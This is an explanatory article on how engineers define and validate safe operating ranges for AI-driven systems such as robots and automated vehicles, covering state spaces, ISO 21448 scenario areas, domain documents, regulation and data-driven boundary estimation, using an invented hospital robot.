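# Defining a safe operating range for an AI system whose possible states cannot all be listed

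## Feasible, tested and safe states, and why they cannot be listed

A safe operating range is the set of conditions, with stated limits, in which the people responsible for a system let it run because they have evidence that it is safe there. For a simple machine, the range can be printed on a plate. A passenger lift, for example, has a maximum load, and an engineer can test the lift at that load and somewhat above it. The range is much harder to define for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) to perceive their surroundings and choose what to do. Whether a driverless car or a hospital robot behaves safely depends on the light, the surface under its wheels, what the people nearby do and many other things. Nobody can list all the combinations, let alone test them. Engineers still have to decide where such a system may run, even though their tests can cover only a small part of the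 conditions it will meet.

### States, scenarios and an invented robot

A state is the values, at one moment, of everything about the system and its surroundings that affects whether it behaves safely. This includes the machine's own condition, such as a worn brake or a nearly flat battery. The state space is every combination of values those variables could take, including combinations that never occur. A scenario is a sequence of states over time, with the actions and events that link them. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an office robot. The robot in a corridor that staff also use is a snapshot, which the guidance calls a scene, while the robot and a person approaching the same corner from opposite directions make a scenario.

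Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry medicines between wards. (The example and its figures are invented.) The robot travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and finds its way with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. Its designers list ten factors that affect its safety: its speed, load and battery charge, the corridor width, the light level, the wetness of the floor, the slope, the number of people nearby, the speed of the nearest person, and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

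The robot never has access to the whole state. ISO 21448 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for road vehicles that can behave dangerously even when no part has failed (ISO, 2022). According to the standard, a complete snapshot of the state can exist only in simulation, because real-world sensors give an incomplete and possibly mistaken version of it. Two states can therefore differ in a way that matters and still look identical to the robot.

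### Four sets of states

The feasible states are those that can occur in a given deployment, whether or not anyone has thought of them. For the robot, they include everything that can happen in that hospital's corridors, including at four in the morning and during a fire drill. The tested states are those in which somebody observed and judged the robot's behaviour before deployment. However long testing lasts, it covers only a finite number of isolated states, and some may not be feasible, since testers can simulate a corridor that the hospital doesn't have.

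The operating domain is the written description of the conditions the system is meant for. Engineers in driving and aviation call it the operational design domain, or ODD; Hawkins and colleagues call it the operational domain model. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), such descriptions "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. They can include conditions that never occur and omit ones that do. The hospital's document might allow for ramps steeper than any in the building and leave out the wheelchairs that porters park outside radiology. For driving, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points to a separate term in the standard ISO 34503, "target operational domain", which covers where a vehicle will operate, while the ODD covers the conditions it is capable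 of handling.

The safe region is the set of states from which the system will in fact stay out of harm, which is a stronger condition than being out of harm now. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.5² ÷ 2, or about 1.13 metres, to stop from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second. If it is moving at that speed and a patient is standing 1 metre ahead in a corridor too narrow for swerving, a collision is certain even though it hasn't happened yet. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls these inevitable collision states and treats them as the normal case in robot navigation. Removing every such state leaves what control theorists call the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes as the set of states from which failure can be avoided for all time.

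Even that is too generous for the hospital, because it counts a state as safe if some controller could avoid the collision, and the hospital has only the controller it bought. If the robot's software takes half a second to react, the robot travels another 0.75 metres before it brakes and needs about 1.88 metres in all to stop. It can't stop in time for a patient 1.5 metres ahead, though an ideally controlled robot could. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses this narrower set, which is the largest collision-free set that the system never leaves when it follows its own motion rule. Safety also depends on how other people move. Almost no state is safe if a patient may sprint at the robot from any angle, so any claim about a safe region relies on assumptions about how the surroundings can change.

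The safe operating range differs from all four sets in that people choose it. A sound deployment needs two things to hold at once, where the sign ⊆ means "lies inside":

states met in use ⊆ safe operating range ⊆ safe region

The hospital can address the left-hand half directly. If the robot can detect that it is near the edge of its range, it can slow down or stop before it crosses. The right-hand half depends on evidence, because nobody can see where the safe region ends and a passed test is evidence of safety, at most, near the point tested. This is a reason to draw the range inside the safe region with margins, and often to make it smaller than the written domain. For example, a robot whose domain allows 1.5 metres per second might run at 1 metre per second until the evidence improves. More testing may justify a wider range, but to enlarge the safe region itself, the designers have to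 change the robot or its surroundings.

### Why nobody can write the list

If someone could list every feasible state and test each one, the range could consist of the states where the robot passed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and Hawkins and colleagues write that the set of scenarios on an urban street "is simply too large". Size is only part of the problem, though. There are three separate obstacles, and each leaves engineers with different options.

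One reason is that many variables are continuous, so there are infinitely many speeds between 0 and 1.5 metres per second. The usual answer is to divide the range into bins, here five bins 0.3 metres per second wide, and to let one test anywhere in a bin stand for the whole bin. This works only if the robot behaves alike throughout the bin, which it may not. Suppose a patient is standing 1 metre ahead and the robot's speed is in the bin from 0.9 to 1.2 metres per second. Counting the half-second delay, the robot needs 0.86 metres to stop from the lower speed and 1.32 metres from the higher. A test at the lower speed would pass, even though the robot would hit the patient at the higher speed. If designers know which end of a bin is worse, they can test there. Otherwise they need narrower bins, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that too little detail hides differences that matter to safety, while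 too much produces so many combinations that the analysis becomes intractable.

That multiplication is an obstacle even when each factor has only a few values. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, the hospital would need about 18.6 years to try them all. A simulator running a thousand tests a minute would need about a week, but with twenty factors it would need about 181,000 years.

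Engineers can still test a sample of the combinations. They describe a family of scenarios by the ranges of its parameters and draw individual cases from it. A week of physical tests at one a minute gives roughly 10,000 random draws, which is plenty for estimating how often the robot fails across all combinations. But the draws are unlikely to include any particular bad combination, since the chance of drawing a given one of the 9.8 million is about one in a thousand. Such bad combinations are realistic. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle that causes a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places. The paper concludes that producing a comprehensive set of such cases by hand is infeasible, and uses language models to search for them.

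The ten factors also omit variables that nobody has thought of. For example, the invented hospital has a glass door at the end of one corridor. Much of the laser light passes through the door, so the robot records open space. (Hawkins and colleagues use a similar case, a translucent door that lidar may fail to detect, to show why a domain that lists only "doors" is too coarse.) Once someone notices the problem, the designers can add an eleventh factor, the transparency of nearby surfaces. If that factor has five values, the number of combinations rises to 48,828,125 and the testing time to about 93 years.

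An undefined number of states is a more serious problem than a large one, because no amount of computing speed can solve it. Before anyone noticed the glass door, the designers had an exact count that covered everything on their list. They could have run all 9,765,625 tests between opaque doors without learning anything about glass. Even after finding the eleventh factor, they still cannot know whether there is a twelfth.

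Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) discuss this obstacle most fully in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. An open context, such as a public road, has infinitely many characteristics and interactions, so no formal description can be complete. It also changes, so new characteristics can appear after release. They also point out that which characteristics matter depends on the machine. Metal structures may be relevant to a vehicle that uses radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Similarly, the glass door matters to a robot that relies on lidar but might not matter to one that also carries ultrasonic sensors. Designers therefore cannot look up a master list of relevant variables for "a hospital", and changing a sensor can make an old list wrong.

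Neither bins nor samples drawn from the list can account for a variable that is missing from it. Trials in the real building can reveal its effects, because unlisted variables are present there too. A robot that spends a month in the corridors may well encounter the glass door. Statisticians can use the rate of such surprises to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of state still unseen, without knowing what those states are. The estimate holds only while the hospital stays much as it was during the trial.

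The rest is caution, which depends partly on how the domain treats anything it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, an industry format for writing domains. The restrictive mode excludes anything not specified, and the permissive mode includes it. The restrictive mode is the better default for safety, since a permissive domain would include the glass door without supporting evidence. But even the restrictive mode would include a glass door if the document lists "doors" without specifying their material. And if the document does exclude a door, that door is still in the corridor, and the robot has to recognise it in order to stop.

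### The four areas of ISO 21448

The best-known scheme for keeping track of these states comes from driving. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a vehicle's specification or technical performance. For example, a specification might omit an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot process. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Hodge and colleagues apply the scheme to autonomous systems in general, and it fits the invented robot fairly well.

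| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a nurse crosses a well-lit corridor and the robot stops in time | Area 2: the robot slides on a wet ramp with a full load |
| Unknown | Area 4: a balloon drifts across the corridor and the robot passes it safely | Area 3: the robot drives into the glass door |

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), the four areas divide up the scenarios inside the operating domain. Areas 3 and 4 together then match the red zone that Hawkins and colleagues draw, which contains the scenarios within the written domain that nobody has identified. Hawkins and colleagues want that zone to be as small as possible.

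Scenarios move between areas as the work continues. When a porter reports that the robot has bumped the glass door, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the designers then fit an ultrasonic sensor and the robot stops reliably, the scenario moves to area 1. The hospital could instead close that corridor to the robot, which would remove the scenario from the domain.

This scheme depends on the word "hazardous", but Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour". Attempts to reconstruct a meaning from the standard's other terms are circular, because those terms already rely on it. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm. The missing definition matters in practice because United Nations rules on automated lane keeping require auditors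 to be competent in ISO 21448, and German approval rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Until a manufacturer settles on its own definition, the border between areas 1 and 2 is partly a matter of choice.

The aim is also stated loosely. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, describe the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, which means shrinking area 3. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, quote the standard's "ultimate goal" as an argument that the remaining risk is sufficiently low, and they stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could shrink area 3 considerably by discovering and fixing a hundred scenarios that each occur once a century, but still leave too much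 risk by missing a glass door that the robot meets every week.

Risk is a better target than the area, which nobody can measure anyway. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that meet the standard's requirements.

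Under the standard, developers therefore evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, but must show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. After release, manufacturers must monitor vehicles in the field, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

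## Writing down the operating domain

Before the hospital can measure what its tests cover, someone has to write down what the robot will do and where. Engineers disagree about what this document should cover. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of the operational design domain from work on driving in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One includes everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another includes only the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. A buyer who confuses the two will mistake a list of things the robot may encounter for a list of things it can handle.

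The University of York's guidance uses the stricter meaning. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to show that the system can do its job safely throughout the written domain. Developers can't show this at the start, so the document begins as a set of assumptions, which the team revises as evidence comes in.

### From the robot's task to its scenarios

The guidance begins with what the system does without human help, because this determines which parts of the surroundings matter. Its example is an office robot that can carry small packages but can't load or unload them, so safe loading depends on a person. The invented hospital robot drives, picks its route and calls the lift, while a nurse fills and unlocks the drawer. One machine may need several domains. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a review from the French transport ministry, quotes American guidance from 2017 that companies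 should document a domain for each automated driving system on a vehicle. A car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams and also parks itself would have two domains.

The team then lists what the robot will interact with as part of its job, such as lifts, doors and ramps. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to include "non-mission interactions" too, which are encounters unrelated to the task. In the hospital, these might include a cleaner's cable across the floor or a child who tries to ride on the robot. Osborne and Hawkins also record when the system may run, for how long, and where the customer forbids it to go. Their robot delivers packages in a university building during the day and stays out of stairways and toilets.

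Each element needs a range that somebody can check. The robot can check a limit of "no more than six people within three metres" by counting, whereas "busy corridor" is too vague. Osborne and Hawkins advise specifying the quantity that directly affects safety rather than its cause. Rain matters because it can make a surface slippery or obscure a sensor, and engineers can monitor friction and blocked sensors more reliably than they can forecast rain at an exact spot. For the hospital, one entry for floor grip covers mopping, spilled drinks and burst pipes.

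Some combinations of values cannot occur, and removing them saves work. The ten factors in the invented example, with five values each, gave 9,765,625 combinations. Suppose the hospital's only ramps are in its widest corridors. Slope and width then have 9 possible pairings instead of 25: a flat floor at any of five widths, and four gradients at one width. If nobody is nearby, the speed of the nearest person has no meaning, which cuts the pairings of those two factors from 25 to 21. The total falls to

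5⁶ × 9 × 21 = 2,953,125

At one test a minute, that would take about 5.6 years instead of 18.6, which is still far too many tests. Each exclusion also relies on an assumption about the building that can become false. For example, ruling out ramps in narrow corridors would be wrong once a contractor installed one. The team should therefore exclude only impossible combinations and keep rare ones in the domain. Even in a hospital with emergency lighting, a corridor could be both dark and full of people if that lighting failed during an evacuation.

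The list so far describes single moments. To turn it into scenarios, the team adds what the robot is trying to do and how the people and objects around it move. Osborne and Hawkins wrote out a single scenario, a robot following its planned path through an office, and attached twelve conditions that could hold alone or together, including a blind corner, a door in the way, a flat battery and bad lighting. Since each condition can be present or absent, the scenario has 2¹², or 4,096, versions. Osborne and Hawkins found the text hard to maintain and switched to activity diagrams, a kind of flowchart.

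The last step is validation. Hawkins and colleagues split the claim about the domain into two parts, that it includes every feature that could affect safety and that it describes each one in enough detail. The hospital's draft fails on both because it leaves out the wheelchairs parked outside radiology and mentions doors without their material. For the scenarios, the guidance recommends a fixed format, review by experienced people from different backgrounds, and simulations so that the reviewers picture the same events. The team then takes any problems the reviewers find back to an earlier step, where it may expand or shrink the domain.

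### How much detail to include

The glass door shows what happens when a domain is too coarse, as does a translucent wall. Hawkins and colleagues give a second example, a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. If its domain lists only "people", the developers may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so the guidance lists them as separate elements. The hospital might also list wheelchair users separately, because their footplates could stick out below the lidar's scanning height.

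It is just as easy to include too much detail. Osborne and Hawkins describe and reject an approach in which the analyst classifies every conceivable object at the start. A piece of furniture would have entries for its type, dimensions, regularity of shape, colour, texture and opacity. With five values for each, there would be 15,625 kinds of furniture, without counting where each piece might be placed. The designers would then have to make the robot detect and classify all of them. Osborne and Hawkins expect this to produce over-engineered robots and recognition software fitted too closely to its training data.

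The team prefers to start with a minimal description of the operating domain. The first draft for a robot in an office lists only moving objects, biological or mechanical, and static ones, such as furniture, walls and doors. At that stage, the team knows that the robot must detect these objects and keep its distance, but not whether it must tell them apart. The team adds a detail when safety analysis shows a need for it. After each round of design decisions, the team updates the domain, repeats the safety analysis and sets new safety requirements, which lead to further design decisions.

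Osborne and Hawkins tried this on the university robot. The first domain included little beyond rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Their analysis then showed that some static objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. Once they had chosen sensors, they added three such objects to the domain: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. They also added the building's light levels, angles and colour temperatures. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three objects under all the lighting conditions. In the dark, the robot needed both its lidar and its point-cloud sensing to detect static objects. The team made this a safety requirement and used it to identify which combinations of darkness and sensor failure would take the robot outside its domain.

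With this method, it was possible to find a problem much like the glass door without cataloguing every object in the building, but that depended on somebody asking what the sensors would miss. An analyst working down the long list that Osborne and Hawkins reject would have reached opacity without any insight. Starting small is therefore safe only if the analysis is good. Osborne and Hawkins have tried the approach on one robot, with models drawn by hand, and acknowledge that they have not yet integrated it with ordinary safety engineering.

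The hospital could get most of the benefit of both approaches by using the long list as a set of questions. Staff would need six short discussions to decide whether each of the six properties of furniture matters to this robot. Only the properties that matter would go into the domain, so nobody would have to list the 15,625 combinations.

A deeper disagreement is about what the document is for. Some researchers use the domain to confine the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins argue the reverse, that the analysis must always be complete and the domain need only be as detailed as the analysis requires. They seem to be right that the analysis should determine the domain's detail, because if the domain limits the analysis, nobody will analyse what the domain leaves out.

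### Lists, ontologies and layers

The simplest way to write down an operating domain is as a list of ranges, which a computer can use as a search query. The British project MUSICC used such queries to let users search its catalogue of driving tests for scenarios within a given vehicle's domain. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (Connected Places Catapult, 2021), written by the project team, concludes that simple queries would not support all the likely uses and that the industry needs a more sophisticated language.

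A plain list treats each limit separately, which is a weakness when one limit depends on another. The invented robot needs about 1.88 metres to stop from full speed on a dry floor. If a wet floor halves its braking, it needs 3 metres, and it would have to slow to about 1.1 metres per second to stop within 1.88 metres. The hospital wants a rule that links speed to wetness, but with a list of independent ranges, it would have to ban wet floors or impose the lower speed everywhere.

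An ontology can record such links. It is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. The hospital's ontology might state that a glass door is a kind of door, that every door has a material, and that a door joins two spaces. Software can then apply a rule about doors to glass ones, reject a door that doesn't join two spaces, and flag any door whose material is missing. Researchers can also attach probabilities to the entries. But an ontology contains only the properties its designers thought of, so if they had forgotten material, the software would not flag its absence.

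Engineers working on automated driving often organise their descriptions with the six-layer model, which German researchers developed for road traffic. The model also works quite well for a building, as this version for the invented hospital shows.

| Layer | On the road | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network and guidance | Lanes, markings, signs | Corridors, ramps, floor markings |
| 2. Structures alongside | Buildings, barriers, trees | Walls, doors, handrails |
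| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, diversions | A closed ward, scaffolding |
| 4. Movable objects | Vehicles, pedestrians | Beds, patients, staff |
| 5. Environment | Weather, light | Lighting, wet floors |
| 6. Digital information | Signals sent to vehicles | Lift calls, the robot's map |

Layer 3 is probably the most useful prompt for the hospital, because its floor plan shows none of these things.

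ISO 34503, the international standard for describing the domains of automated vehicles, has three main headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. It grew out of an earlier British specification, according to the British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). The institution has since rewritten that specification as guidance, with extra examples and more on the grammar. OpenODD, the format with the restrictive and permissive modes, adds a syntax that machines can interpret. Its developer, the standards organisation ASAM, saw a need for a format that simulators could use, and wants descriptions in it to be measurable and verifiable.

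Shared headings make it easier to compare two manufacturers' domains or reuse a library of tests. But they don't specify how finely to divide each heading, so a document can follow the standard and still be too coarse for a particular machine's sensors.

### Domains that include staff and patients

Most entries in a car's operating domain are physical, such as road types, weather and other traffic. People appear mainly as road users to avoid or as the driver who takes over. With a medical device, staff and patients are part of how the device works.

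Suppose the hypothetical hospital also buys a pump that sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose from a glucose sensor and a record of meals. The pump's operating domain has to cover the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, whether the sensor sits properly on the skin, and when the nurse records lunch. It doesn't need to cover corridor width. Each dose also changes the patient's condition, so the state in the afternoon includes the doses given that morning.

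The ward's written procedure requires the nurse to record each meal as it arrives. On a busy day, the nurse serves lunch at half past twelve and records six patients' meals together at two. If the pump gives its mealtime dose when the entry appears, the insulin comes an hour and a half late, when the patient's glucose may already be falling. Human factors specialists call the procedure "work as imagined" and what the nurse actually does "work as done". A domain copied from the procedure would contain only prompt entries, so the pump would pass every test based on it without being tested on late ones.

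A rule in the document against late entries won't help much, because the nurse has five other patients to care for. The hospital could instead include a delay of up to two hours in the domain and test the pump with it, or ask the manufacturer to make the pump check when the meal was eaten. Either way, somebody has to spend a shift on the ward to learn that the delay exists. A medical device's statement of intended use is a good starting point because it identifies the patients and users, but it describes only the use the manufacturer planned.

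The delivery robot has a milder form of the same problem. Its manual says to keep the top clear, but a porter with full hands will put a box of blankets there and cover the lidar.

### Searching for missing variables

Domain documents tend to leave out things like the box of blankets. Hazard analysis gives engineers a systematic way to look for such gaps. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, analysts take each element of a design and ask what would happen if it were absent, greater or less than intended, or late. Osborne and Hawkins apply the same idea to each entry in their domain model. One dangerous combination they found was light of 11 lux or less (very dim for an indoor space), a lighting failure and an infrared camera fault, which together could leave the robot effectively blind. For less severe conditions outside the normal domain, they define a reduced domain with tighter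 restrictions.

HAZOP works from existing entries, so it is better at finding bad values and combinations than at finding new variables. Incident records can supply variables that nobody thought to list. The hospital probably has years of reports of trolleys and beds hitting people, which would show where the blind corners are. These reports are less useful for faults specific to robots, such as lidar failing to detect a glass door, because porters don't rely on lidar. For those faults, the hospital needs reports from other buildings where robots use similar sensors.

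Field data comes closer to the actual deployment. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the written scenarios against data collected from systems in operation, to make sure the specification includes everything those systems encountered. Before its robot drives anywhere, the hospital could mount the robot's sensors on a trolley and have a porter push it around for a month. Somebody would still have to compare the recordings with the building, since the glass door would show up in them as open space.

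People who know the site can fill some of these gaps in an afternoon. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that the target operational domain of an automated vehicle should name the actual route or area, because parts of the safety case, such as a review of a particular route for hazardous stretches, depend on it. A description such as "a corridor two metres wide" could fit any hospital. The cleaners know which corridor is wet at five in the morning, and the porters know where the wheelchairs collect. But people stop noticing what they walk past every day, so it helps to send someone new to the site round with them.

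### The 2026 United Nations regulation

For cars, a written domain is becoming a condition of approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. One of the two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it. The other, a technical regulation with the same technical foundation, serves as a template for other countries, including the United States and China. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

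The law firm Sidley Austin summarised the January draft of the technical regulation in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under that draft, manufacturers must describe:

- the geographic limits of the domain
- the roads, including their type, condition and speed limits
- the environment, including weather and lighting
- the main dynamic elements, such as other road users and the traffic context

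The domain then supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules set no fixed test procedures, and regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

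They also do not specify how much detail to give for each item. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the working group behind the rules lists a taxonomy for domain descriptions among the matters that the original versions did not address. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same motorway at different levels of detail, and an approval authority would have to judge whether each description was detailed enough.

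A guidance document may settle some of this, and the forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Experts at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, have proposed changes to the draft. In one of these, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), they point out that dependencies exist between particular values as well as between attributes. The hospital's ramps are an example, since a sloping floor is possible with only one corridor width.

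Another WMG proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, corrects a passage on the grounds that the domain does not define how traffic behaves. A domain can therefore include cyclists without assuming anything about whether they stop at red lights. Any safe region depends on such assumptions, and they have to go into the scenarios, where an auditor can question them.

### The domain a neural network has learned

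Even a carefully written domain uses human categories such as "pedestrian", "fog" and "door". Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that a machine-learning component does not work with these categories. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and produces outputs according to patterns in its training data. The inputs it handles well form their own domain, which may not have the same boundaries as the written one. The network may perform well in conditions that are hard for people, such as rain, and fail on inputs that no person would find confusing.

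They illustrate this with a picture of street art on a building, which an object-recognition network labelled as a bus. Their serious example is the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated driving system kept changing its classification of her, and each time lost track of where she was heading. Any reasonable description of a city street would include a person pushing a bicycle across it, and better wording in the domain document would not have changed how the software classified her.

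Ryan and McDermid conclude that developers who rely too heavily on the human description will gain false confidence from their tests. They think that tightening the description, testing more unusual cases and adding training data will close a few more gaps at best. They propose that developers use the human description to design the component, then examine the trained model to find its actual domain. Engineers include each gap between the description and the actual domain in the safety analysis and, where possible, deal with it elsewhere in the system, for example by adding another sensor. They retrain the network only if the risk is severe and they have no better way to reduce it.

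The unsolved part is how to probe a neural network. Suppose the invented robot uses a camera and a neural network to help the lidar detect people. The developers could show the network thousands of images of patients, changing the posture, clothing and lighting a little at a time, and record where detection fails. They might find that it misses people under blankets in wheelchairs, who are well inside the written domain. But posture, clothing and lighting are again categories chosen by humans, so the search could miss a failure that depends on a pattern in the pixels with no everyday name. Ryan and McDermid recognise this difficulty, writing that the method needs some translation between the model's internal workings and the real world. They also warn that retraining may move the borders, which would mean repeating the safety work.

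Ryan and McDermid's objection is stronger than their remedy, which they propose in a short position paper with no experiment and are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". The objection is a good reason not to treat a written domain as evidence about a network. It is a weaker reason to put less effort into writing one, because the hospital still has to decide which corridors to open to the robot, and nurses can't follow a rule stated in pixel values. In their sensor tests, Osborne and Hawkins did a modest version of what Ryan and McDermid want. They started with a list written by people, put the awkward objects in front of the equipment, and revised the domain based on the results.

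Interrogating a driving system may become harder as car makers adopt end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. When a separate component detects objects, engineers can at least check its output against a list of the objects it should have found, but an end-to-end model need not produce any detections to check. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems are black boxes, which give a limited view of how they reach decisions and make it difficult to reconstruct the causes of an accident. Japan proposed that the group identify and discuss the issues before it considers amending the new rules.

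## Estimating from data which states occur and how often

A written operating domain describes the conditions people expect a system to encounter. Data recorded in the system's real surroundings can correct it by showing which combinations of conditions occur and how often. The combinations that occur define the domain's boundary. Testers can use their frequencies to judge how much a failure matters, since the boundary alone doesn't distinguish common conditions from rare ones, such as a fire drill.

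Suppose a porter at the invented hospital has completed the month of recordings with the sensor trolley. The hospital then has hundreds of thousands of recorded states, each a row of numbers such as corridor width, slope and distance to the nearest person. (All the hospital's figures are again invented.)

### Gaps inside a box or a convex hull

The simplest boundary is a box, which runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each variable. If the corridors are between 1.5 and 3 metres wide and the floors slope by up to 8%, the box includes a 1.5-metre corridor with an 8% slope, even though the hospital has no such corridor because its only ramps are in its widest corridors.

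A convex hull is a tighter fit. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points, like a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. But it also contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If the data include a flat corridor 1.5 metres wide and an 8% ramp 3 metres wide, the hull includes a 4% ramp 2.25 metres wide, which doesn't exist either.

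A convex hull can enclose dangerous states as well as impossible ones, which only waste tests. Suppose that in the data the trolley always passed people with a metre to spare, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The hull would include the midpoint, where the trolley hits the person. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* rejects convex hulls because they can make a system appear safe in conditions for which there is no data.

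### Building a boundary from recorded states

The paper instead proposes drawing a small zone around each recorded state and joining the zones. Its software first sets some records aside for later. It then merges remaining records that are too close together for the sensors to distinguish, so that an hour parked outside radiology doesn't count as thousands of separate states. Each record left after merging becomes an anchor point.

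Every anchor has a local affinity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close another state is to it. For a single variable, the local affinity of state x to anchor i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2wᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between them and wᵢ is the width of the anchor's kernel, the bell-shaped curve that describes its influence. With several variables, each has its own width. The software sets the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. It gives isolated anchors much narrower kernels, so that one stray record can't claim a large area.

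In the trolley example, suppose one anchor is 1 metre to the left of a person and another is 1 metre to the right, with kernels 0.5 metres wide. A pass 0.75 metres to the right of the person has an affinity of 0.88 to the right-hand anchor and almost none to the left-hand one. The midpoint has an affinity of about 0.135 to each.

The method combines the local affinities with a formula called a noisy-OR:

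α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

This total equals the probability that at least one of n independent events occurs, if each local affinity is the probability of one event. At the midpoint it is 1 − 0.865², or about 0.25. The total never exceeds 1, but many small affinities can produce a large total, so the kernels have to get narrower as data accumulate. In a synthetic test with fixed widths, the boundary moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units beyond the true edge as the researchers added anchors. When they let the widths adjust, the overshoot fell to 0.1 units.

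Developers may already know of states that must stay outside the range, such as the collision at the midpoint. The algorithm finds the one with the highest affinity, narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until the affinity of every such state is below a chosen ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.01, narrowing both of the trolley's kernels to 0.3 metres is enough, because the midpoint's affinity falls to about 0.008. But this also lowers the affinity of the harmless pass at 0.75 metres, from 0.88 to 0.71.

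The last step is to set the minimum affinity a state needs to count as inside. The hospital chooses a false-exclusion budget, which is the share of genuine states it is willing to leave out by mistake. Suppose it chooses 10% and has set aside 999 records. It calculates each record's affinity, sorts the values from lowest to highest, and uses the 100th as the threshold. (In general, the threshold's position in the list is the budget times one more than the number of records, rounded down.) A new state from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

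This guarantee, which statisticians call split-conformal calibration, requires the new states to come from the same mixture of conditions as the old ones. Recordings from June can't support it in January, when visitors bring in rain that wets the floors. The guarantee also limits only how many states the boundary wrongly leaves out, not how many unsafe states it lets in.

### A trial on aircraft collision avoidance

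The paper's main practical trial uses VerticalCAS, an open-source program that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built it as a simplified imitation of ACAS Xa, a new collision-avoidance system for large crewed aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

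- the height of the other aircraft relative to the pilot's own, up to 8,000 feet above or below
- the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated horizontally, up to 40 seconds
- the previous advisory

Once a second, the program issues one of nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to an instruction to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The program is meant to prevent near misses, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the variables into 65, 39, 39, 41 and 9 values, which gives 36,481,185 states, and calculated a score for every advisory in every state.

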